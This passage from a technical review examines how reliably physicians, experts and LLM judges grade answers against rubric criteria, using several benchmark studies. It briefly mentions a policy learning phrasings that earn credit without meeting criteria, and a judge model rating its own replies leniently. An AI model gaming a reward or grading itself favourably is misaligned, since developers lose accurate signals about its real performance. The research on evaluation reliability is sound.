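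The 81.8% residual includes differences between the answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the answer itself. If one answer clearly sends the patient to hospital and the next clearly doesn't, the ratings of two physicians who agree about both still add to the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as noise in the physicians' judgment.

The split rate roughly separates the two. Two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, so the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125. Subtracting the variance due to differences in the physicians' general strictness leaves 0.108. The residual is 0.148, so at least a quarter of it comes from differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

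The rest is real disagreement, which has several possible causes. One physician may always accept vague advice where a colleague wants specifics, two physicians may read an awkward sentence differently, or someone may tick the wrong box at the end of a long session. Borgohain and Mariathas distinguish stable differences from ones that would change on another day, but they can't measure either because no physician graded the same case twice. They guess that day-to-day instability could make up 20–40% of the residual, based on a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician reads each criterion, it accounted for more than half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, or about 8% of the total. Some physicians therefore seem to have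 their own stable reading of particular criteria, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Having two graders per case is also a serious limit, because the HealthBench data fit two different situations. In the first, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other on every case, so two picked at random would disagree about 22.6% of the time. In the second, all physicians would agree on 55% of cases and be evenly divided on the rest, so two would disagree 22.5% of the time. A few more graders per case would nearly always reveal the majority view in the first situation, but in the second, almost half the cases have no majority view.

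Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict whether physicians split. The criterion explained 3.9% of the variance, or 6.9% with another statistical model, and they conclude that better rubrics alone won't remove the ceiling on agreement. That conclusion is too pessimistic for the evidence. Whether two particular physicians split on one case is largely luck, so even an important feature will explain only a small share of the variance. A share of 3.9% means that the criteria's split rates typically lie about 8 percentage points above or below the average. When the cases were grouped by the behaviour they test, split rates ranged from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking context. Borgohain and Mariathas also didn't rewrite any criteria, so they couldn't measure how much clearer wording would help.

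### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The clearest predictor was missing information. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Uncertainty is *reducible* if the user left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, so that a follow-up question could resolve it, and *irreducible* if the medical knowledge is unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases.

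| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement. They are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 for prompts with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 for prompts with none. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of 2.55.

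Unsettled medicine makes no detectable difference to agreement among the physicians. They were deciding whether an answer did what a criterion described, not choosing a treatment, and they could check whether an answer admitted uncertainty without resolving the uncertainty themselves. When a question is vague, however, a physician has to guess what the user meant before deciding whether the answer is adequate, and two physicians may guess differently.

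However, the comparison is observational, and the regression doesn't control for the criterion. Vague prompts may come with different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for the right details. Cases about seeking context had the highest split rate, so those criteria may account for part of the 2.55. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in splits, so much of the disagreement would remain even after making every prompt complete.

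### Criteria written for one case

The consensus criteria have to fit many conversations, so they might be vaguer than criteria written for one patient. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with its own 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two independent groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1 for each model, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 and averaged 0.772.

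In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japan and had two physicians grade an answer to each conversation. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the most to make criteria checkable, by having physicians split each expected answer into small claims and link every medical claim to a passage in a source. Three physicians who had not written the rubrics then each gave 1,296 verdicts on answers about laboratory reports.

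| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Zheng and colleagues | about 77% | about 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Hisada and colleagues | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 92.3% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The HealthBench row uses the two-grader calculation above. For the second row, raw agreement and kappa are derived from the mean macro-F1 and the two groups' rates of "met", 51.0% and 54.3%. The first three studies have almost the same raw agreement. HealthBench has much lower kappa and macro-F1, mainly because 77% of its verdicts are "met", compared with about half in the other two. Writing criteria for a specific case did not, by itself, raise agreement among physicians above about 77%.

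The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because Zhao and colleagues measured each physician against the verdict of the other two, with a fourth settling ties. In the simple model, 92.3% agreement with that kind of reference corresponds to about 88% between two individual physicians. That is still well above the other studies, plausibly because the physicians judged small claims with a source attached. Agreement also varied with the type of claim. The physicians' mean macro-F1 was 0.962 on whether an answer did a calculation correctly, but 0.801 on whether it applied the evidence properly to the patient, where individual kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

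A yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' answers to economics tasks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for one formal yes-or-no criterion, 0.17 for a yes-or-no criterion on argumentation, and 0.30 for coherence, which was scored from 0 to 3. As with the Korean essays, agreement was higher on the summed score (0.65) than on some of the individual criteria.

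Zheng and colleagues looked at what physicians disagreed about when agreement was poor. In one case, a patient had long-standing diabetes, chest tightness and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6's answer named the likely problems and warning signs, but many criteria required explicit instructions, such as exactly when to seek emergency care, or not to change medication without advice. The groups differed over whether general advice was enough. Macro-F1 was 0.253 on this answer, far below what random verdicts would give, and 0.921 on another model's answer to the same case. The two groups must have given opposite verdicts on most of the criteria for the first answer, as would happen if one accepted general advice throughout and the other never did. Averaging over 30 criteria wouldn't cancel a difference like that, so it would shift the total score.

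The ranking of models by agreement is less informative, because different physicians graded different models. The four models with the highest agreement were the only ones for which the second group had more than 20 graders. It had at most 12 for each of the others, so a few unusual graders could have lowered agreement on those models.

### Experts with different thresholds

Business experts may lack the shared training and guidelines that physicians have, and a shared rubric doesn't necessarily make up for this. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 scores from experienced technical and business specialists on 307 product ideas that language models developed from patents. The rubric has six dimensions, with a written description for each score. On innovativeness, for example, a 2 means a known use that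 nobody has fully explored, and a 4 means something surprising and novel.

Agreement was often no better than chance. For ideas from natural language processing, alpha was 0.48 for market size and 0.33 for innovativeness, but 0.06 for how specific the idea was and −0.23 for whether customers need it. A negative value means the experts agreed less than they would have by scoring at random. The experts' average scores also varied widely from one expert to another, especially for need and market size.

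Alpha can be low even when experts prefer the same ideas. If one expert scores three ideas 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the ideas identically, but alpha is only 0.55 if the scores are treated as evenly spaced. The scoring procedure may also have lowered alpha. Experts stopped scoring an idea if it was too vague or technically unworkable, so the ideas that reached the later dimensions were more alike.

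Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts share some sense of which ideas are strong, because the ideas that two experts scored above their own median overlapped more than expected from alpha. But the overlap measure isn't corrected for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33, and at least one of the reported figures is no higher than that.

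A better test had language models predict an expert's scores, using examples of either that expert's earlier scores or other experts' scores. The expert's own examples were more useful on most dimensions, which would not be expected if experts disagreed only because of random error. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, alpha for need was 0.40 with the expert's own examples and 0.19 with other experts' examples, and for market size it was 0.26 and 0.05. There was no difference for innovativeness, and the expert's own examples did slightly worse for competitive advantage.

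In one case, an expert gave a 2 for innovativeness to a tool that adapts medical-record screens to each user's role. The judge with that expert's history also gave a 2, while the judge with mixed histories gave a 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology, but they applied different standards for novelty.

### Disagreement as error and as difference in values

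Arora and colleagues list ambiguous criteria and differences in risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement in HealthBench. Ambiguous criteria can be fixed, but differences in risk tolerance may remain even when everyone understands a criterion perfectly.

If disagreement among physicians is error, the reward should be based on the verdict they would reach with enough care, and adding graders helps because a majority can outvote one grader's mistake. The remaining errors add noise to training but don't push the policy in any particular direction, unless the graders share them.

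If graders disagree because they hold different standards, adding more graders only gives a more exact count of how many hold each one. Whether a single reward can lead to an answer that everyone accepts then depends on how the standards relate. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to say when to seek emergency care. Seventy percent of physicians accept "get help if it gets worse", and 30% want specific signs, such as trouble breathing. A reward that follows the majority gives both kinds of answer full credit, so it doesn't train the policy to name the signs. If the reward is instead the share of physicians who would say "met", the vague answer gets 0.7 and the specific one gets 1.0, which leads the policy to the answer that everyone accepts.

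This works because an answer that satisfies the strict physicians also satisfies the lenient ones. It fails when people want opposite things, as the tenants did when some preferred brief answers and others thorough ones. A policy that maximises the average will always favour the majority's preference. Even with better measurement, the developer has to choose between the groups openly or leave the choice to whoever happened to grade. Training on individual standards, as in the business study, avoids a single compromise but requires a history of judgments from each person.

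The medical data don't show how much of the disagreement is of each kind. In HealthBench, the individual physician had a small effect, which is evidence against large, fixed differences in strictness but not against different views about particular patients.

### Agreed verdicts on the wrong criteria

Even if the physicians agreed on every verdict, the criteria could still be the wrong ones. Hisada and colleagues' adaptation for Japan illustrates this, because a word-for-word translation keeps foreign emergency numbers, support services and treatment guidelines. If a criterion requires an emergency number that doesn't work in Japan, two Japanese physicians will readily agree that an answer giving 119, the correct number there, fails it. Hisada and colleagues had an automated judge grade the same answers with both versions of the rubric. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria,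 compared with 7.3% when the judge merely graded again.

People who approve the same criterion can also disagree when they apply it. The reviewing physicians in the Japanese study both approved 93.6% of the adapted criteria without changes, but agreed on only 75.6% of verdicts when they applied the criteria in the same sitting. The high approval rate is some evidence that the criteria are sensible, though reviewers who see a finished list may find it easier to accept a criterion than to notice that one is missing.

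Rubric criteria can also be checked against medical guidelines. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, did this for the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. The guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28 and did not mention 67, and most of the rest were not clinical. Measuring agreement between graders would not have revealed any of the 28 contradictions. Neither guideline checks nor grader agreement can show what a rubric leaves out. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts errors into medical answers and grades both versions with the same rubric. Unless an error changes the verdict on some criterion, the altered answer normally gets the same score as the original, however well the graders agree.

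A more puzzling result in Zheng and colleagues' study is that physicians' own answers met a smaller share of the criteria than the models' answers did. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. When physicians graded the 11 models on 250 cases, they marked just over half of the criteria as met. The two sets of cases were not the same, and busy physicians may have written short answers that left out things they would have told a patient in person. But the rubrics may also require more than a good answer needs, and so reward models for covering everything. Testing this would require asking physicians whether they would rather a patient received the physician's answer or the model's, which the study didn't do.

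## Reliability of the automated judge on each criterion

During training, a language model judges every criterion, so its mistakes go straight into the reward. HealthBench's judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which is weak evidence that its verdicts are right. In tests against more carefully settled labels, judges ranged from near-perfect to barely better than guessing, depending largely on which criteria the researchers kept.

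### Counting the two kinds of mistake

To test a judge, researchers have both people and the judge label whether an answer meets a single criterion. A *false credit* occurs when the judge marks the criterion as met but people marked it as unmet. A *false rejection* is the reverse.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, use *balanced accuracy*, which gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight however common each verdict is. If $r_m$ is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and $r_u$ is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet, then

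$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_m + r_u)$$

One part of the RuVerBench benchmark has 698 met criteria and 145 unmet ones. A judge that labeled every criterion "met" would be 83% accurate on this part, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Balanced accuracy also determines how much of a real difference between answers reaches the reward. Suppose one answer meets a one-point criterion and another doesn't. On average, the judge gives the first answer $r_m$ points and the second $1 - r_u$, so the average gap is

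$$r_m + r_u - 1 = 2\,\mathrm{BAcc} - 1$$

The measured gap is 80% of the true gap when the judge's balanced accuracy is 90%, but only 12% when it is 56%. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer meets the criterion. A policy can break that assumption during training by learning which phrasings get credit without meeting the criterion.

### Research reports and coding sessions

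RuVerBench has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion. In 1,615 of them, the judge reads a research report written by an AI system, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other 843, it reads the full record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens and including every command and its output. Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One removed criterion asked for "the most up-to-date information" without giving a date.

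Hired annotators and colleagues of the researchers then labelled every case independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table shows the balanced accuracy of six of the 18 judges.

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
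| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score about as well as people, but the way the final labels were chosen largely determines the human scores. The two groups of people disagreed on 9.6% of cases, and the final label matched one group's answer each time. Their average raw accuracy therefore had to be 95.2%, whether or not the labels were correct. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the final label, and a judge that got the case right was marked wrong.

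Many of a judge's "unmet" verdicts can also be wrong even when its balanced accuracy is high. If GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on met and unmet criteria in the coding sessions, its balanced accuracy of 89.4% would mean that it marked about 15 unmet criteria as met and 74 met criteria as unmet. More than a third of its "unmet" verdicts would be wrong. When nearly every answer meets a criterion, the "unmet" verdicts distinguish one answer from another.

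### Disputed cases in instruction following

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges can tell whether an answer follows instructions, such as listing items from oldest to newest or staying in the character of a shy child. People wrote or checked the criteria, and the answers were ordinary responses from nine open-weight models, with no planted errors.

Models also produced most of the labels. Four judges first read each answer with its whole checklist, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed became the Hard set, and the researchers dropped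 the others.

| Balanced accuracy | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | – |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

On the Hard set, o3 scored highest, but it had an advantage because it had helped make the labels. It had agreed with every label after reading the other judges' reasons, yet it matched only 84.8% of them when it judged alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at a disadvantage because it was one of the four original judges, and the Hard set consists of cases where those four disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong each time.

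The labels are also uncertain. Two people checked 160 cases from the two sets and agreed with the labels on 85.0% of them (kappa 0.70). A judge that always gave their verdict would therefore score only about 85%, so the best results on the Hard set may be close to the highest score the labels allow.

GPT-OSS-120B's two scores on RubricEval (89.6% and 75.9%) are close to its two on RuVerBench (88.9% and 77.1%). GPT-4o's results vary more. It agreed with Xie and colleagues' team members on 90.9% of criteria, by weight, in their study of small judges, but scored 56.0% on the Hard set. Much of this variation comes from how the criteria were filtered. Pan and colleagues removed cases on which judges readily agreed, keeping about 3,500 of more than 20,000 criteria, while Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous ones. A developer whose rubric contains both kinds should expect a result in between, and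 can only find out where by labelling a sample of the rubric's own criteria.

### Criteria that judges misread

Peng and colleagues compared judges' explanations with the annotators' and found two common mistakes. The first is accepting an answer that meets only part of a requirement. For example, one criterion required a table row with a study's title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B gave full credit to a row with the market, the period and the main conclusion. The second is adding a requirement that isn't in the criterion. One answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it for not explicitly calling the filters necessary.

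Judges sometimes also replace a criterion with a seemingly more sensible rule. When a criterion required output in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave credit for English because the user had written in English.

In the research reports, judges scored higher on format and numbers than on logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In the coding sessions, criteria about tool use and project rules were the hardest to judge, since a judge may have to check every command in the session. Scores for single categories are imprecise, however. Only about 92 coding criteria concern tools, and if they failed at the usual rate, about 16 were unmet. Changing the verdict on one of those 16 would then move a judge's score by three points.

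On RubricEval, most judges had trouble with topic scope, format, general quality, task completion and staying in character. Several of these leave room for interpretation, but format doesn't, and a program could often check it. Some weaknesses are specific to one model. For example, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, compared with 94.7% for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Medical answers

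*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies. In the 13 it compares on raw agreement, automated judges matched experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it. The tasks vary too much for these figures to estimate one quantity. The lowest agreement came from sorting links between medical terms into four categories, and the highest from scoring multiple-choice questions based on treatment guidelines.

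One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very easy to meet because any verdict on a yes-or-no question matches at least one expert whenever the experts disagree. Another judge in the review had a kappa for checking medical concepts that fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts.

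*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PhysAssistBench*, which tests assistants that look up hospital records and question simulated patients on a physician's behalf. It reports 95.37% agreement for its judge on 3,864 rubric items, which is at the high end. Many of the items concern facts in the record, such as whether the assistant reported a lab value correctly, and leave little to interpret. Corrected for chance, the agreement (kappa) would be 0.91 if half the items were met, but 0.74 if 90% were. All the answers also came from one model, and the judge may be less reliable on another model's style. In RuVerBench's coding sessions, the ranking of the judges changed somewhat with the model that had produced the session (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89).

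Automated judges are much less reliable when a criterion calls for clinical judgment. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 50 HealthBench conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. The criterion was whether the reply dealt appropriately with the missing information, by asking a question or qualifying its advice. Four models served as judges, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the 200 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts.

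One clinician approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%. The four automated judges approved between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5). All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both.

| Judge | False credits (of 24) | False rejections (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 |
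| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 2 |

The table treats the stricter clinician's labels as correct. Against these, GPT-5.5 caught only 7 of the 24 inappropriate replies, and its balanced accuracy was 63%. If its judgments were used as a reward, the average difference in reward between appropriate and inappropriate replies would be only about a quarter of what the clinician's labels would give. Against the more lenient clinician's labels, it still wrongly credited 9 of the 15 inappropriate replies.

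The sample is small, and the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies (kappa 0.47), so it is unclear which of them a judge should match. The deletion was also crude. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the sample, 24 broke off mid-word, and Afrasyab considered 14 still answerable. However, the judges were further from the clinicians on the replies where the missing information clearly mattered, which suggests that bad test cases did not cause the leniency.

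GPT-5.5 also judged its own replies leniently, marking 14% of them as overconfident, while the other three judges marked 30%. Some of that gap reflects its leniency towards every model, but about ten points remained after adjusting for this, with a wide margin of error. A developer who uses one model as both policy and judge risks rewarding faults that the model fails to detect in its own replies.

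### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

An automated judge can evaluate an answer on one criterion per call or on the whole rubric at once. With ten criteria and 16 answers to each prompt, the first method takes 160 calls per prompt and the second takes 16.

Pan and colleagues compared the two on part of RubricEval, with judges that explained their reasoning before each verdict.

| Balanced accuracy | Easy, one per call | Easy, whole list | Hard, one per call | Hard, whole list |
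|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.0% | 77.2% | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call worked better throughout, but the Easy set was almost bound to produce that result. Its labels came from four judges, including GPT-4.1, that considered each criterion separately. It also includes only criteria on which those judges disagreed when they read the whole list, so at least one of them made a mistake in that format. The gaps of four to five points on the Hard set are probably a better guide. Asking for reasons first added seven to nine points over the two sets together, though these labels also came from judges that gave reasons.

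People labeled RuVerBench's data, so its comparison doesn't have this problem. When Peng and colleagues put two to four criteria in each call for the research reports, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For the coding sessions, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points at five. This is probably because the evidence for each criterion is scattered across a long record, which the judge has to search several times in one pass.

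These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria. Perhaps 30 of them were unmet, so one verdict in a small category could move the overall score by three or four points. The scores are therefore too noisy to show whether judging two criteria per call is safe, but that noise is too small to explain losses of 20 or 30 points.

Scoring all the criteria in one call may also encourage a halo effect, and errors in the same direction within an answer distort its total more than independent errors do.

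### Small judges, repeated votes and panels

A training run needs many verdicts, so developers would like to use a small judge. Qwen3.5-9B was only 6.6 points behind the best judge on research reports, but 17.8 points behind on coding sessions. Size alone isn't a reliable guide to how well a model judges, since Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of similar size, performed close to chance on the reports.

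Weaker judges also depended more on their instructions. In the coding sessions, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore make another less accurate.

Asking the same judge several times is another way to spend computation. If it gives the right verdict with probability $p$ on each independent run, the majority of $k$ runs (for odd $k$) is right with probability

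$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

If each of the judge's votes on a criterion is independently correct with probability $p$, the majority of three votes is correct 97% of the time at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.3$, the majority is correct 22% of the time with three votes and 10% with nine. Voting reduces random variation in the verdicts, but it makes a judge that is usually wrong on a criterion wrong more often.

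Peng and colleagues ran each of six judges nine times. In the coding sessions, voting across runs improved most judges by 0.5 to 4.5 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points worse with nine. It was wrong in most runs on about a fifth of the criteria, where a single run was right only 10.5% of the time. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.68 points between runs, so a developer who reran it and compared only the totals would have found it very steady.

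A panel of different models can help if its members make different mistakes. In the healthcare review, Li and colleagues note that panels had some of the highest agreement with experts, at 90% and 96%. But those panels worked on different tasks from the single judges, so the tasks may explain the difference. Afrasyab compared panels and single judges on the same replies. The kappas below measure agreement with each clinician.

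| | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "Met" if two of four judges say so | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "Met" if three of four say so | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| "Met" only if all four say so | 0.56 | 0.38 |

With 50 replies, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.2 or more, so the table doesn't establish which method is best. Nor does it suggest that pooling verdicts is better than picking the right judge. Requiring all four judges to agree reduced false credits against the stricter clinician from GPT-5.5's 17 to 8, but produced 9 false rejections against the more lenient clinician. The stricter clinician approved only 74% of the 31 replies that all four judges approved.

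### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges is less useful when its members make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for shared mistakes between two very different kinds of judge. They tested two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, against three inexpensive language models that reason before they answer. In September and October 2026, the judges gave verdicts on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels.

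The decision models performed well for their price. In 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The language models cost at least 16 times as much. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, Jev was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.4% to 79.6% for the language models.

The two kinds of judge also made many of the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model. This saved money, but even with the best possible cut-off, the combination was at most 2.7 points more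 accurate than the best single judge.

On criteria with several score levels, the judges (Jev and the three language models) agreed with one another more than with the human labels in all seven datasets. For the assistant replies in HelpSteer2, weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more, was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Some of this gap could come from errors in the labels, which lower the judges' agreement with people but not with each other. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The judges scored lower than people did in six of the seven datasets, which would do little harm to a reward if the shift were the same for every answer.

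Peng and colleagues report in RuVerBench that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. They conclude that each judge fails in its own way, but the overlap is much higher than it would be if the errors were independent. Because these judges are rarely wrong, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, if overlap means the cases both judges got wrong as a share of the cases either got wrong. By that measure, when one judge is wrong on the reports, another is also wrong about 28% of the time, compared with about 7% overall. A panel could still correct many of these errors. The 96% for Jev is much higher partly because it covers only the mistakes Jev was surest of, which are likely to be cases where something in the text misleads everyone.

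Because of such shared errors, agreement among judges can't replace a comparison with people. Two judges that make identical errors agree on every case, however often they are wrong. In Afrasyab's study, the four judges had a kappa of 0.65 with one another, but none exceeded 0.55 with either clinician.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a study of exam grading, finds that once the judges had a rubric, differences between them accounted for just 0.2% of the variance in scores. This is good evidence that a cheaper judge would give similar marks on such exams. But the judge's share of variance normally reflects how much graders differ in overall strictness, so it can be tiny even when they often disagree about particular answers, as HealthBench's physicians did.

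Exams with official answers are also easy to judge, because the examiners have already decided what earns each mark and the judge only has to recognise it in the student's answer. A criterion such as "deals appropriately with the missing information" leaves the judge to decide what counts as appropriate, and two clinicians who read the same 50 replies set different thresholds for it.

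## Experiments that reword the rubric

When a criterion is open to interpretation, its wording may affect the verdict as much as its meaning does. Researchers can test this by rewriting criteria while keeping the answers and the judge fixed. A paraphrase should leave the verdict unchanged, and a rewrite that means the opposite should reverse it. A judge that marks every criterion as met would pass the paraphrase test but fail the reversal test.

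### Reversed criteria

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed one criterion for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed the same answers under both versions. Its verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma-7B and 32.2% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Random verdicts would have reversed in about 50% of cases.

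The judge did worse than a coin because it usually marked both versions as unmet:

| | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 168 | 322 |
| Unmet both times | 824 | 646 |
| Met both times | 8 | 31 |

This could be a habit of answering "unmet", but some of these verdicts may also have been correct. The criterion "tells the parent to call an ambulance" can be reversed as "does not tell the parent to call an ambulance" or as "tells the parent not to call an ambulance". An answer that never mentions ambulances meets the first reversal but fails both the original and the second reversal, so "unmet" is correct for those two. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversals, and the researchers checked by hand that each one reversed the intended meaning, but either kind of reversal could pass that check.

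Bagaria and colleagues also avoided this problem in a test that changed the answer instead of the criterion. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%, so a reward based on its judgments would reflect only about a fifth of the true difference between two such answers. Some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the result still suggests that the judge is weak.

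Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dates from 2024 and has about seven billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a judge of similar size and age, was also far behind the best judges on RuVerBench's research reports. The low reversal rates are therefore weak evidence about the judges a developer would choose now.

Rewording worked much better in a case from the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. The literal translation of one criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and the adapted version required Japan's 119. Hisada and colleagues had a judge assess the same 54 answers under both versions. It marked none as meeting the literal version and 48 as meeting the adapted one. The other six advised an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number, so the judge was right to fail them. This is only one criterion, and a number is easy to check.

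### Predicting verdicts without the answer

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy on new HealthBench criteria was between 80% and 88%, depending on which of four models had written the answers. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

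The researchers see this as a warning that the wording may drive the verdicts. But the text of a criterion should predict verdicts to some extent, because some things are harder to do than others. Most medical answers suggest seeing a doctor, but few give the correct starting dose of a particular drug. Some HealthBench criteria describe mistakes and may well begin with "fails to". A decent answer seldom makes the mistake, so "unmet" is usually the correct verdict. HealthBench physicians' verdicts also varied with the criterion.

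A better test would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If the text predicted the judge's verdicts much better than it predicted the physicians', the judge would probably be reacting to something in the wording that physicians ignore.

### The same rule as a requirement and as a negation

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, changed the grammar of each criterion but kept its meaning. They tested 12 rules for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation. They wrote each rule as a plain requirement and as a negated sentence with the same meaning. They also wrote a narrower form of each rule in two ways, with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice...") and with the matching exception. Six low-cost judges applied every version, in English and Korean, to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed ones.

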